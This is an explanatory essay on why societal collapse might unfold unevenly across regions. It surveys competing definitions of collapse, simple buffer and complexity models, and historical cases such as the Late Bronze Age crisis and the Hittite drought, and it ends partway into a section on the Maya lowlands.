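# Why Societal Collapse Would Differ by Region: Fast Failure, Slow Adaptation and the Limits of Global Models

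## What collapse means and how it can differ between regions

Societal collapse is the breakdown of a society to the point where it can no longer keep its people safe, uphold its laws or supply food, water and other necessities. Archaeologists and historians study past cases such as the Western Roman Empire and the Maya cities of Central America. Political scientists study the failure of modern states, and researchers in the younger field of risk research study whether climate change, war or disease could bring down societies that exist today. One claim is that a future breakdown would be uneven, with some regions failing within months or years while others adapt over decades, whereas popular warnings often treat "civilization" as a single thing that will stand or fall. Testing whether a breakdown would be uneven requires a definition of collapse, and researchers do not agree on one.

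### Four definitions

The most influential definition of collapse is probably the one the anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave in his 1988 book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*: a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Dynamic Collapse Concept for Climate Change* that the two dimensions of complexity here are inequality in access to resources and the variety of social roles, such as professions and cultural groups. A nation state that breaks up into chiefdoms, for example, has dropped to a lower level of complexity. Tainter also set time limits, which Middleton (2017) quotes at length in *Introducing Collapse*. The society must have been at its level of complexity, or on the way to it, for more than one or two generations, and the loss must take no more than a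 few decades. Tainter classes slower or milder losses as weakness and decline.

Jared Diamond, whose 2005 book *Collapse* brought the subject to a wide public, gave more weight to population. He defines collapse as a drastic fall in population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both, over a considerable area and for an extended time. He concedes that the line between a bad decline and a collapse is arbitrary. Middleton, an archaeologist, is concerned instead that population and political order can change independently. The Black Death killed perhaps half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but European states survived. Detroit shrank from nearly 2 million people to 714,000 because its residents left to find work elsewhere. An archaeologist might find similar abandoned houses in both places, although the causes were different.

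The ecologists Cumming and Peterson (2017) tried to replace such judgments with tests. Their paper, *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, sets four conditions for the collapse of a society together with the ecosystems it lives from. First, the system must lose its identity, meaning that its key actors, parts and interactions disappear. Second, this must happen fast, which for human societies typically means in less than 25 years, about one generation. Third, the loss of people, wealth, infrastructure or habitat must be substantial. Fourth, the consequences must last for more than a generation, so a quick recovery rules out a collapse.

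They don't specify how much loss is substantial, but they list figures from well-known cases. The end of the Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia cut the number of settlements by 40% and the settled area by 70%. The lowland Maya of Guatemala lost over 90% of their population between about 790 and 890, and Detroit lost 60% in 60 years. Applied strictly, the test of speed would exclude the Maya and Detroit, since both declines took well over 25 years.

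The fourth definition, from Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo's *Climate change and the threat to civilization* (2022), is the loss of a society's capacity to maintain essential governance functions, especially security, the rule of law and the provision of necessities such as food and water. It sets no time limit. In the later paper on the collapse concept, Steel and colleagues added that the loss must affect most of the population and be difficult to reverse, so a three-day power cut after a storm does not qualify. They also distinguished collapse from state failure, because a central government can fall while local governments, companies and aid networks keep meeting people's needs.

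### What ended when the colonial empires ended

The choice between these definitions can determine whether an event counts as a collapse. In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo give the example of the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century. Imperial administrations and their hierarchy of rule disappeared within a few decades. If collapse means the loss of complexity, this was a collapse, and one that most people would celebrate. It was also a collapse by Diamond's definition, because a drastic loss of political complexity is enough even where the population grows.

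Under Cumming and Peterson's criteria, whether the end of a colonial empire counts as a collapse depends on which system is being considered. The empire as a political unit lost its identity quickly and permanently, so the only open question is whether it lost enough capital. A farming district in one of the colonies may have kept its villages, fields and markets throughout, in which case the district did not collapse. If collapse instead means losing the capacity to meet basic needs, the end of an empire is not a collapse as long as the successor states can keep order and feed their people. A successor state that could not do so collapsed, whether or not the empire did.

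Cumming and Peterson regard this dependence on viewpoint as a strength, since it forces people to say what they think has collapsed. Steel and colleagues criticize the definition for a different reason. They argue that a test based on lost identity has trouble distinguishing collapse from other major changes in a society. A worldwide switch from fossil fuels to renewable energy by 2050 would, they say, meet all four of the ecologists' criteria for collapse, even though its purpose is to prevent one. Oil companies and pipelines would disappear permanently within about 25 years, at great cost to their owners. Steel and colleagues raise the same problem with Tainter's definition, using one of his own examples. Tainter holds that the Byzantine Empire saved itself in the seventh century by drastically shrinking its government, but by his definition that looks like a collapse.

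These objections are good ones when the question is whether people will have enough to eat in the future. From here on, collapse therefore means the loss of a society's capacity to maintain security, the rule of law and the supply of basic necessities, except where a study defines it otherwise. The drawback is that this capacity is hard to see in ruins. Scholars of the Maya agree that the class of divine kings had largely disappeared by about 1000 CE, but they still dispute whether ordinary people starved or moved away. Many archaeologists think that past collapses struck elites hardest, or at least most visibly, and peasant farmers least. A historical study may therefore describe a state as collapsed even if its farmers' lives changed little.

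### From local collapse to global collapse

Collapses can also differ in how far they spread. Steel and colleagues describe three scenarios for a world under climate change. In a local collapse, vulnerable places break down while societies elsewhere largely adapt; Syria's civil war is a suggested example. In the broken world, a name they borrow from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, collapses of cities and sometimes of whole nations are widespread. Some large cities and national governments survive, but unlike the societies that adapt in the first scenario, they live with lasting shortages of food and water. In a global collapse, people have all but abandoned every large city, no functioning nation state remains, and the world's population has fallen significantly.

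One scenario can also lead to the next. Surviving states in a broken world have already lost much of their strength, and further climate impacts could cause them to collapse too. Global collapse might then be the end of a process that starts small and lasts a century or more. If so, regions could collapse decades apart and still all collapse eventually, so the gap between failures would be poor evidence that the surviving regions are safe.

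*A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse* (Steel, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons for expecting collapse to be a long process. Every society has some ability to adapt, and people who have valuable things will go to great lengths to protect them. They hold off threats for decades, rebuild cities after disasters, farm more intensively and pass reforms. Present-day societies have far more resources for this than any earlier ones.

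That reasoning suits pressures that build slowly, but it applies poorly to a nuclear war or a fast pandemic, which could strike many regions within weeks, before any of them had time to build or reform anything. Even for climate change it is tentative. The cases that historians and archaeologists have studied were local, so Steel and colleagues call the mechanisms that might turn local collapses into a worldwide one "somewhat speculative". A slow process also doesn't guarantee that collapse is far off. In *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches consider a global climate collapse within this century a non-negligible risk.

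### Whether, when, how fast, and what comes after

The same amount of warming can pose very different risks to different regions. A rise of 1.5°C might create an intolerable risk of collapse for the Maldives, a low-lying island state, but not for Canada. Regions can differ in whether they collapse, when and how fast they do, and whether they recover.

Regional differences in the timing of collapse, its speed and the recovery afterward are largely independent. Two countries may collapse thirty years apart. They may also start to collapse in the same year, one over a single winter and the other over a decade. Even if they collapse at the same time and speed, one may rebuild while the other does not. Evidence about when collapse happens therefore does not show whether a country will survive. The usual claim, that some regions fail fast while others adapt slowly, conflates speed with outcome,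 because a country that adapts for forty years may have avoided collapse or only delayed it.

Speed needs the most care because writers on collapse measure it against different standards. Tainter says a collapse takes a few decades at most, while Cumming and Peterson say it typically takes less than 25 years. Cumming and Peterson plot some form of capital, such as population or wealth, against time. They count a fall as an abrupt collapse if it is steeper than a chosen rate, goes deeper than a chosen threshold (80%, say) and lasts. A gradual decline may end just as low without ever being that steep. Other scholars find such time limits too short, since famous collapses, including those of the Western Roman Empire and the Maya, often took a century or more. The chemist Ugo Bardi uses no absolute numbers. In what he calls a Seneca collapse, after the Roman philosopher, the fall only has to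 be faster than the rise, so a Roman decline of more than two centuries can still count.

Collapse can also begin slowly and end abruptly. In *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of 'Nodes of Persisting Complexity'*, King and Jones (2021) distinguish this mixed pattern from a "long descent", in which many causes wear a society down over years or decades with no single starting event. In the mixed pattern, each loss makes the next more likely, until a sudden break takes away most of what is left.

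A seawall shows how this could happen. Steel and colleagues point out that a two-meter wall costs more than twice as much as a one-meter wall because it needs a broader base and larger cranes. Each further rise in sea level therefore takes more of a community's budget. Meanwhile, the wall encourages people to settle behind it. For decades, the expense may be the only visible problem. Then a storm breaches the wall, the remaining structure keeps the water from draining away, and the flood does more damage than it would have done to the smaller town that stood there before.

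In *The risk of climate ruin*, Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016) conclude from the literature that past collapses were rapid by historical standards but still took decades. The historical record therefore gives little support for the idea that a region could collapse within months. That idea has to rest on evidence from modern wars and from simulations of catastrophes that no society has experienced.

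### Terms for what happens to a region

Researchers use a few terms to explain such differences. Two of the examples below come from Tuvalu, which Steel and colleagues study in detail. Tuvalu is a Pacific state of about 11,000 people on nine small islands.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | A sudden harmful event | Drought destroys a year's wheat harvest |
| Stressor | A harmful pressure that lasts for years or decades | The sea around Tuvalu rises by about 5 mm a year |
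| Exposure | How strongly a shock or stressor reaches a place | Tuvalu lies 1.83 m above the sea on average; Switzerland has no coast |
| Sensitivity | How much harm a given amount of exposure does there | A jump in world grain prices hurts a country that imports most of its food more than one that grows its own |
| Adaptive capacity | The ability to change practices, institutions or supplies so as to reduce later harm | Farmers with money and irrigation switch to a new crop |
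| Buffer | A stock that people can draw down in a crisis | A public granary holds six months of grain |
| Resilience | The ability to keep or recover essential functions after a shock | Engineers restore a city's electricity within days of a storm |

Researchers define vulnerability as the combination of exposure, sensitivity and adaptive capacity. The Notre Dame Global Adaptation Index, a country ranking that King and Jones use, measures all three. For food, it measures exposure by the projected change in cereal yields, sensitivity by dependence on imported food, and adaptive capacity by child malnutrition and farmers' use of fertilizer, irrigation, pesticide and machinery.

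A buffer only delays failure, whereas adaptive capacity lets a society change so that it may avoid failure. A country with six months of food in its granaries may avoid hunger if it can use that time to plant other crops or find other suppliers; otherwise it goes hungry six months later than a neighbor without reserves. Adaptive capacity has limits too. The glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, distinguishes soft limits, where a remedy may exist but is currently out of reach, from hard limits, where no action can avert an intolerable risk. More money can ease a soft limit, but people on an atoll can't retreat to high ground at any level of spending because there is none.

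Other sources define some of these terms differently. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* uses "exposure" for the presence of people, property or ecosystems in places where harm could occur, and "hazard" for any potentially harmful event or trend, including both shocks and stressors. The meaning of "resilience" varies even more. Some authors use it for a return to the earlier state, and others for the preservation of some function through a disturbance, even if much else changes. Steel and colleagues warn that a society can be good at returning to its earlier state and still be unsustainable. For example, fossil fuels help people rebuild after each storm but make later storms worse.

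### The claim in three premises

With these terms one can state the case for uneven collapse as an argument.

1. Regions differ in their exposure to the shocks and stressors that could cause collapse.
2. Regions differ in sensitivity and adaptive capacity, so equal exposure does unequal harm.
3. The links between regions are too weak to erase these differences.

If all three premises hold, regions will not all collapse together, and some may not collapse at all.

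Few researchers would deny that exposure and vulnerability vary between regions. Bettis and colleagues define climate ruin as a worldwide event but see no reason to expect its impacts to be even. Steel and colleagues expect collapse risks to advance at different rates because vulnerability is unequal and climate change affects some places earlier and more strongly. How much exposure varies depends on the catastrophe. If a shock hit every region with similar force, the argument for regional differences would depend almost entirely on sensitivity and adaptive capacity.

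The third premise is the most disputed. Regions depend on one another through trade, finance, migration, energy and conflict, which researchers call coupling, and Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of past and present societies, expects that a collapse today would be global. The premise requires only that coupling leave a good part of the differences between regions in place. Trade in food can reduce those differences by letting a country with a failed harvest buy from one with a good harvest. But when prices jump, governments may ban exports to keep grain at home, which drives prices up further and puts more governments under pressure to do the same. The shortage then spreads unequally, because exporters keep their grain while importers go without. Strong coupling could therefore widen the gap between two regions. It defeats the third premise only if it spreads enough harm to bring down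 regions that would have survived on their own.

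## Why the same shock can break one society and spare another

Even if a drought cut harvests by the same fraction everywhere, countries would not run out of food at the same time. Part of the reason is arithmetic, because small differences in how well societies cope can become large differences in how long they last. Theories of collapse are attempts to explain why some societies cope better than others, and why a society sometimes loses its ability to cope during a crisis.

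### How long a buffer lasts

An invented example makes the arithmetic visible. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real country. A society keeps a buffer B of food in its granaries. A lasting drought destroys an amount s of its harvest every year, and people can make up an amount r by planting other crops or buying abroad. The granaries cover the rest, so they last

T = B / (s − r) years.

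Suppose the buffer is 30% of one year's food needs and the yearly loss is 10%.

| Yearly coping capacity r | Yearly gap s − r | Time until the granaries are empty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 3.75 years |
| 5% | 5% | 6 years |
| 8% | 2% | 15 years |
| 9% | 1% | 30 years |
| 10% or more | none | never |

Societies with coping capacities of 8% and 9% would look almost identical to an observer, yet the second lasts twice as long. One more percentage point of coping capacity adds about six months for a society at 2% and fifteen years for one at 8%, and it makes one at 9% permanently safe. The gain per extra point is roughly B/(s − r)², which grows without limit as r approaches s. Survival time grows only in proportion to the buffer, so doubling the granaries doubles the time.

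The same steepness hurts societies near the threshold when conditions get worse. If the yearly loss rises from 10% to 12%, the society at 2% fails after 3 years instead of 3.75. The society at 9% fails after 10 years instead of 30, and one at 11%, which had been safe, now fails after 30. These figures measure the time until failure begins, not how fast order then breaks down.

The least realistic assumption is that r stays constant. Suppose the crisis drains the treasury, so a society that starts at 9% loses a point of coping capacity every year. Its granaries are empty early in the eighth year instead of after thirty years. Now suppose that people in the society at 2% learn from the drought and gain two points a year. The yearly gaps of 8, 6, 4 and 2% use up two-thirds of the buffer. From the fifth year on, this society no longer needs the buffer, so it outlasts the one that started out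 stronger.

If people learn only half as fast, the granaries run out at the end of the fifth year, before the gap has closed. A buffer of 40% would have been enough.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) uses much the same arithmetic in a thousand-year simulation. It estimates how much of the time a technological civilization is active, partly to assess the chances of detecting one on another planet. Each of ten imagined futures starts with a stock of resources and loses a fixed amount every year. The civilization collapses when the stock reaches zero or a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for some decades and restarts with part of its original stock.

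In the Deus Ex Machina scenario, the stock is 900 units and the drain is 1.3 units a year. At that rate the stock would last 692 years, and the first collapse in the simulation came after 689 years on average. The civilization then lies dormant for about 70 years and restarts with 35% of its stock, which lasts only another 242 years. The second collapse would therefore come at about year 1,004, just after the 1,000-year simulation ends. Small random variations in the inputs determine whether it happens before the end of a run, which fits the average of about 1.5 collapses per run.

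Blanco and colleagues found such thresholds in most of the futures that were prone to collapse. Near them, a slightly lower drain or a slightly fuller recovery moved a civilization from mostly dormant to mostly active. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Wie Phönix aus der Asche* (2026), which appears to describe this study, made the thresholds its headline result. They call for some caution because Blanco and colleagues chose the input values to suit the story of each future, without using observations. Some of the thresholds also depend on the length of the simulation, because a stock that lasts 1,001 years counts as no collapse. The model also has no regions. Its most useful lesson is that a society that restarts with a smaller stock after a collapse will fail sooner the next time, even if nothing else has changed.

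### Diminishing returns on complexity

In Joseph Tainter's theory, a society that faces raids, floods or bad harvests responds by adding officials, specialists, rules and infrastructure. Each addition uses food, labor or taxes, and tends to keep using them after the problem has gone. People try the easiest solutions first, so later ones take more resources and achieve less. In an excerpt on the website of the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, Tainter writes that the benefits "begin to decline, at first gradually, then with accelerated force". Eventually the society uses its surplus for upkeep and has little left for the next emergency.

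Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2024), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, turned this argument into a simulation. Their society consists of 400 family lines with random social ties between them. At first all of them are laborers. In every round a shock reduces the resource they harvest, usually by a little and occasionally by a lot (the average is about 6%). Total output is

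E = R × (Lᵃ + c × Cᵇ),

where R is the resource that remains after the shock, C is the number of laborers with a tie to at least one administrator, and L is the number without one. The factor c is greater than 1, so laborers with an administrator produce more. The exponents a and b are below 1, so each extra laborer adds slightly less than the one before. Whenever output per head falls below the society's needs, one well-connected laborer becomes an administrator. He or she stops producing, but the laborers tied to the new administrator become more productive.

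The first appointments bring large gains. If 2% of all possible ties exist, a typical first administrator reaches about eight laborers who had no coordination before. By the time there are 100 administrators, about 87% of the remaining laborers are already tied to one. A typical new appointment then helps fewer than one additional laborer and takes one out of production. Once the loss outweighs the gain, output falls, which causes more shortfalls and more appointments, until everyone is an administrator and production stops.

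Two regions could therefore both respond to the same bad harvest by setting up a relief administration and get opposite results. The new officials raise output in a region that has few officials but lower it in one that already has many.

In the model, a high value of c, meaning that administrators made laborers more productive, lengthened survival the most. Societies also needed a minimum density of ties, about 2%, but more ties brought no further benefit. Schunck and colleagues also tested social mobility by letting family lines switch roles at random, and about one switch per round was generally enough to prevent collapse.

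In a run with about eight switches per round, slightly more than half the society ended up as administrators, and output settled at about half of what people needed. The society counts as a survivor only because collapse in this model means zero output. It would count as collapsed if the term meant losing the ability to supply necessities.

Schunck and colleagues concede that without mobility, collapse is "hardwired into the system", because administrators can never return to productive work. They defend this assumption by citing Tainter's view that societies rarely solve their problems by simplifying. But Tainter himself describes how the Byzantine Empire did so. Schunck and colleagues also discuss earlier simulations of competing premodern societies, in which growing complexity and large-scale intensive farming made collapse less likely. In those simulations, the food supply limited the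 size of the warrior class, so the hierarchy could not outgrow the surplus. The disagreement is over whether a ruling class can keep growing while output falls, which probably differs from state to state.

Other models identify different weaknesses. *Simulating Society Transitions* (2013) simulates randomly generated societies with many occupations. The damage from a sudden disturbance depends on both its severity and how productivity varies among the occupations, so the same disturbance can harm two societies differently. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) treats a society as something like a food chain, in which stocks of energy feed one another. Diminishing returns then have a physical cause, the depletion of the resource at the bottom of the chain. For Rome, the depletion of its mines becomes a rival explanation to the growth of its bureaucracy. On that view, a region's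 prospects depend on the resources left in the ground as well as the number of officials it supports.

### Structural pressure and the trigger

Structural-demographic theory focuses more on conflict than on cost. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) describes three pressures that build up over decades. As population grows and wealth becomes more unequal, living standards fall for most people. Meanwhile, a growing number of rich and ambitious people compete for a limited number of powerful positions, which the theory calls elite overproduction. Some of the losers turn against the government and look for followers among the discontented. The state, short of money and legitimacy, becomes less able to settle disputes or pay for relief. At that point, almost anything can trigger a crisis, including an assassination, a recession or a failed harvest.

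In the buffer formula, these pressures lower r before the shock arrives. The shock then lowers it further, because relief and repression cost money that the state doesn't have. The pressures also use up public trust, a buffer much harder to measure than grain. Hoyer and colleagues add that people in power usually respond to a crisis by defending their privileges, which blocks the reforms that might have raised r again.

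England and France show how this could separate two neighbors. Both endured the cold of the Little Ice Age, with failed harvests and epidemics, and both had major upheavals in the 1640s and 1650s. Their other major civil wars did not coincide, which suggests that climate alone was not to blame. Between 1789 and 1870, when the climate had improved, France had a series of revolutions and England had none, although English industrial workers were also poor and restless. Hoyer and colleagues attribute the difference to lower structural pressure in England and a state that could still reform. They explain differences over time within one country the same way. Qing China withstood ecological shocks in the eighteenth century that resembled those of the nineteenth, when the dynasty was falling apart.

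In this theory, regions differ mostly in timing. If pressures rise and fall at different times in different countries, a shared shock will hit some countries when pressures are low and others when they are near a peak. However, the theory does not require the timing to differ. If inequality and public debt rose in many countries at once, many of them would be expected to be vulnerable at the same time.

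### Several stresses in sequence

The geographer Karl Butzer distrusted single-cause explanations of collapse. In *Collapse, environment, and society* (2012), he compared five Old World cases and distinguished preconditions, which weaken a state over decades or centuries, from the triggers that push it into a deep economic crisis. Feedbacks may then make the crisis worse, or a resilient response may slow the decline.

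Old Kingdom Egypt, which broke apart after about 2180 BCE, went through the whole sequence. Its economy and central authority had already been weakening for at least 160 years. The court granted tax exemptions to the funerary estates of powerful men until a significant part of the best farmland was untaxed, while provincial governors grew rich and made their offices hereditary. The Akkadians destroyed Byblos, a port on the Lebanese coast, which cut off foreign trade and probably much of the king's income. Then Pepi II died after an improbably long reign, and royal authority collapsed. The Nile floods may have failed at about the same time, although the dates are too rough to prove it. Rival provinces took up arms, and the fighting made recovery harder. The first breakdown took a few decades, but intermittent warfare and civil strife lasted about 300 years.

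On this account, drought alone is a poor predictor of collapse. A neighboring state might have survived the same failed floods if it had a full treasury and an undisputed heir. Butzer found that institutional failure was the most common early cause across his cases, and he judged civil war or invasion to be as important as any change in climate.

His most striking regional contrast is in how easily farming could recover. The Nile filled Egypt's natural basins each year and washed the salt downstream, so farmers could keep working if the state fell, although the land would feed fewer people. Lower Mesopotamia depended on canals, which took a lot of labor to maintain and far more to rebuild. When the demands for rent, taxes and work became impossible to meet, peasants left their villages for a half-nomadic life beyond the tax collector's reach. The region's population peaked under the Sasanid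 Persians, before the Arab conquest of the 630s, and had fallen by as much as 95% by the time the Mongols destroyed Baghdad in 1258. Nobody rebuilt the irrigation system until the twentieth century. Southern European farms were less productive, but a village could bring them back into use with modest effort.

Geography alone doesn't determine whether a society recovers, however. When the New Kingdom disintegrated around 1100 BCE, Egypt still had the river and basins that had supported a recovery a thousand years earlier, yet it had no significant restoration for almost 500 years. Butzer blames a corrupt bureaucracy and a ruling caste of soldiers and priests with little vision.

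### Organization and rigidity

Mesopotamia's canals also fit the adaptive cycle, which the ecologist C. S. Holling developed to describe ecosystems such as forests. Popular accounts of collapse now use it too, such as Lerch's podcast episode in *Crazy Town* (2026). The cycle has four phases: growth, conservation, release and reorganization. During growth, the system's parts are loosely connected and it has plenty of spare resources. It becomes more efficient and more tightly organized during conservation, but has fewer spare resources and fewer ways to change. A disturbance that would have done little harm earlier can then cause a release, such as a forest fire, which frees resources for the system to reorganize.

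Applied to societies, the cycle implies that long stability is weak evidence of safety. A tightly organized region may do better than its neighbors for decades and then fail faster than they do. The settlement records in *Collapse and continuity* (2021) partly fit this pattern. They cover a rapid change in climate in the northern Fertile Crescent about 4,200 years ago and indicate that the social and economic system of that time was more vulnerable than earlier ones.

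*Societal collapse or transformation, and resilience* (2012), a published reply to Butzer, suggests that a preoccupation with resilience may itself have been the problem, because people needed to be able to transform their society. Butzer's example of such a transformation is western Europe after about 1200, where people changed how they produced and distributed food under repeated environmental crises. The change was slow, painful and decentralized, and he doubts that rulers who silence dissent could have managed it.

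But organization can also save people. Irrigation works and relief systems helped the Ottoman state survive the crises of the late sixteenth century, and in Schunck and colleagues' model, a society with too few ties did badly. Rigidity therefore has to mean an inability to reorganize, which is hard to observe before a crisis. The adaptive cycle has no fixed timetable, so after almost any collapse, a historian can say it came at the end of a conservation phase.

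### Prediction or hindsight

Tainter's theory has a similar problem. In a passage that Boris Smus quotes in his notes on the book, Tainter writes that once marginal returns decline, collapse becomes "a mathematical likelihood, requiring only time". Because he gives no date, a society's survival can never count against the claim. Measuring complexity might help, although Schunck and colleagues acknowledge that such measurements are scarce. One of their examples is the growth of US administrative regulations by about 2,500 pages a year between 1950 and 2000, but a page count can't show whether the benefits of regulation were shrinking.

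Structural-demographic theory is easier to test, because researchers could in principle measure its three pressures before a crisis. Elite overproduction is the hardest to measure because few records count the people who wanted high office and didn't get it, so researchers use whatever traces a society has left. For Qing China, Hoyer and colleagues point to the many frustrated candidates in the civil service examinations. For Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico, they use the growing size of elite houses and the increasing prominence of rulers' images. It is far from obvious that these measure the same thing. The reasoning can also become circular. If historians infer rivalry among elites from a rebellion led by disappointed candidates, they can't also use that rebellion as proof that such rivalry causes rebellions.

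The theory's defenders have reduced the risk of circularity for one dynasty, Qing China, by combining the three pressures into one index and comparing it with a separate count of the years of internal war in each decade. Hoyer and colleagues, who draw on a database of more than 150 past crises, call the link between structural pressure and vulnerability well documented, but say that work to quantify the strength of the effect is still under way. Until that work is done, it will be hard to compare pressure between countries, and forecasting which regions will fail first requires that comparison.

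Better evidence that weakness can be measured in advance comes from the Pueblo societies of the southwestern United States. As a society loses resilience, it should take longer to recover from small disturbances, and researchers can use statistics to detect such changes in a long record. In *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) used yearly records of construction and climate covering eight centuries. They found a loss of resilience before four of the five transformations in that period, when people took up new beliefs, social practices and styles of building. This supports the general idea that societies become fragile before they break. But the study examined transformations that archaeologists already knew about, and a forecaster would also need to know how often the same signal is a false alarm.

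Even good measurements would leave some forecasts very uncertain. Suppose an analyst knows a country's coping capacity to within one percentage point, and the other numbers are the same as in the invented example. A country with an estimated capacity of 2% would fail after 3.3 to 4.3 years, while one at 9% could fail after 15 years, later, or never. Analysts should therefore be much better at identifying regions that would fail within a few years than at telling a slow failure from a successful adaptation.

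## Past crises that struck several societies at once

A crisis that strikes several societies at once gives historians something fairly close to an experiment. If a drought hits a group of neighbors and only some of them fail, drought alone can't explain the failures, and historians can look for what the survivors had that the others lacked. Four such comparisons bear on the claim that collapse is uneven. They cover the eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BCE, the Maya lowlands between the eighth and eleventh centuries, the Black Death, and the Chinese and Ottoman empires in the cold centuries of the Little Ice Age. Some of these events have far more reliable dates than others, which affects how confidently we can say that one region failed before another.

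### The eastern Mediterranean around 1200 BCE

In the thirteenth century BCE, a few kingdoms dominated the eastern Mediterranean and depended on trade with one another. The Hittites ruled most of Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and part of Syria. Mycenaean kings governed much of Greece from their palaces. Egypt controlled Canaan (roughly modern Israel, Lebanon and the land around them), while Assyria and Babylonia shared Mesopotamia. All of them needed tin to make bronze, and most of the tin came from Afghanistan. By 1100 BCE the Hittite Empire and the Mycenaean palaces no longer existed, and Ugarit, a wealthy port on the Syrian coast, lay in ruins.

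Luke Kemp and the archaeologist Eric Cline describe overlapping shocks in a chapter of Izdebski, Haldon and Filipkowski's *Perspectives on Public Policy in Societal-Environmental Crises* (2022). A drought of 150 to 300 years affected lands from northern Italy to Iran. Earthquakes struck cities in Greece, Troy and elsewhere over about fifty years. An official wrote to the king of Ugarit that his household would die of hunger without grain. Raiders arrived by sea, including the groups scholars call the Sea Peoples, whom Pharaoh Ramses III claimed to have defeated. Kemp and Cline think these shocks made one another worse. Hunger drove people to fight or migrate, raids brought down cities, and the loss of each city deprived the others of trade and tax revenue. They date the end of Ugarit to about 1185 BCE and that of Troy to about 1180 BCE, and estimate that the whole network collapsed within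 one or two generations.

In *Resilience and Rebirth*, an excerpt from his book *After 1177 B.C.*, Cline (2024) concludes that each area in that network fell at a slightly different time and took its own path afterward. He explains his ranking of the outcomes in a Big Think interview, *The collapse that accidentally built the modern world*.

| Cline's category | Societies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
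| 1. Flourished | Phoenician cities, Cyprus | The Phoenicians took over sea routes after Ugarit fell; Cyprus exported iron goods and technology |
| 2. Adapted | Assyria, Babylonia | Both kept their kings, religion and writing but later suffered drought, famine and plague |
| 3. Mostly coped | Egypt | It lost Canaan, and at times three or four men claimed to be pharaoh at once |
| 4. Barely coped | Mycenaeans, Minoans of Crete | They lost their palaces and their script, and Greece took about 400 years to rebuild |
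| 5. Disappeared | Hittites, southern Canaanites | The Hittite Empire broke up, though small successor states survived in northern Syria |

Cline calls the ranking a "gut feeling" and would accept Egypt one category higher or lower. In an earlier book, he considered Egypt the only real survivor. The ranking also depends on the date chosen, and Assyria would be graded differently in 1150, 1000 and 850 BCE. According to *After 1177 BC*, The Past's review of the newer book, Assyria did well at first, then needed two centuries to recover from its later troubles. By the ninth century BCE, it was conquering its former trading partners and taking by force what it had once bought from them.

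The Hittites are the best candidate for a fast failure. Manning, Kocik and colleagues (2023), in *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc*, studied timbers from Gordion, about 230 km west of the Hittite capital, Hattusa. The timbers were juniper, which grows narrow rings in dry years. At a modern weather station near Gordion, rainfall dropped below 250 mm, roughly the minimum for growing cereals, in 6.25% of years. The researchers therefore treated the driest 6.25% of ancient years as probable harvest failures, and three of these came in a row in 1198 to 1196 BCE, give or take three years.

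Farmers in the region traditionally stored enough to get through one bad year. Hattusa lay far inland, and nobody could haul enough grain overland to feed it, so the Hittite heartland had to live on its own shrinking stocks. Ports such as Ugarit may also have held back grain because they were short themselves. The court left Hattusa at some point before the city burned.

If one year in sixteen is as dry as those three were, and dry years come at random, a run of three should begin about once in 4,096 years (16 × 16 × 16). The Gordion record has three such runs in 701 years. Droughts cluster, so a ruler who sized the granaries by how often single harvests failed would have built them too small.

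The same count weakens the case for drought as the only cause. One of the other runs, from 1494 to 1492 BCE, fell within the Hittites' history, and their state lasted almost three more centuries. Something must have made the later drought more dangerous. Manning and colleagues point to political and economic strains that built up throughout the thirteenth century, and Cline adds a split in the royal family.

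The archaeologist Joseph Maran has proposed a similar mixture for Mycenaean Greece. In his account, the palaces kept drafting villagers for building projects and wars, which left the countryside with little to spare. When the villages failed, deliveries to the palaces stopped at once. Knapp and Manning (2016) find this persuasive in *Crisis in Context* but note that the key evidence, which would come from rural sites, is missing.

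The societies that survived had different advantages. Drought affected Egypt less, and Egyptian officials in Canaan responded to it by breeding hardier cattle and growing more grain on the dry margins to supply regions farther north. Cyprus had many independent traders, who may have protected it when royal trade broke down. Cypriots also founded new towns when silt filled their old harbors, according to Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended*.

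All this may not have been a single collapse. Knapp and Manning stress that the changes stretched from the mid-thirteenth century through the twelfth, over an area of some 6 million square kilometers. On Cyprus alone, people abandoned towns at various times over 100 to 150 years, and some cities prospered in between. Knapp and Manning also distrust the precise dates in earlier climate studies. One team had dated the destruction of Tell Tweini, a town near Ugarit, to 1194–1190 BCE. Knapp and Manning's reanalysis of the same radiocarbon samples gave a most likely range of 1182–1111 BCE. More recently, the archaeologist Jesse Millek traced 153 supposed destructions around 1200 BCE back to the excavation reports. He rejected 94 of them because other scholars had misdated them, assumed them without evidence or cited them wrongly.

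The Hittite and Mycenaean states certainly ended, but all this makes the order of events hard to establish. Even the tree rings date only the drought. The end of the Hittite Empire must have come between the accession of its last known king, around 1207 BCE, and an Egyptian inscription from 1188 or 1177 BCE that lists the Hittites among the fallen.

### The Maya lowlands

Between roughly 750 and 950 CE, the cities of the southern Maya lowlands, in what are now Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico, lost their kings and most of their people. Some cities farther north on the Yucatán Peninsula were growing at the same time. The north is much drier, so it should have failed first if lack of rain were the whole explanation.

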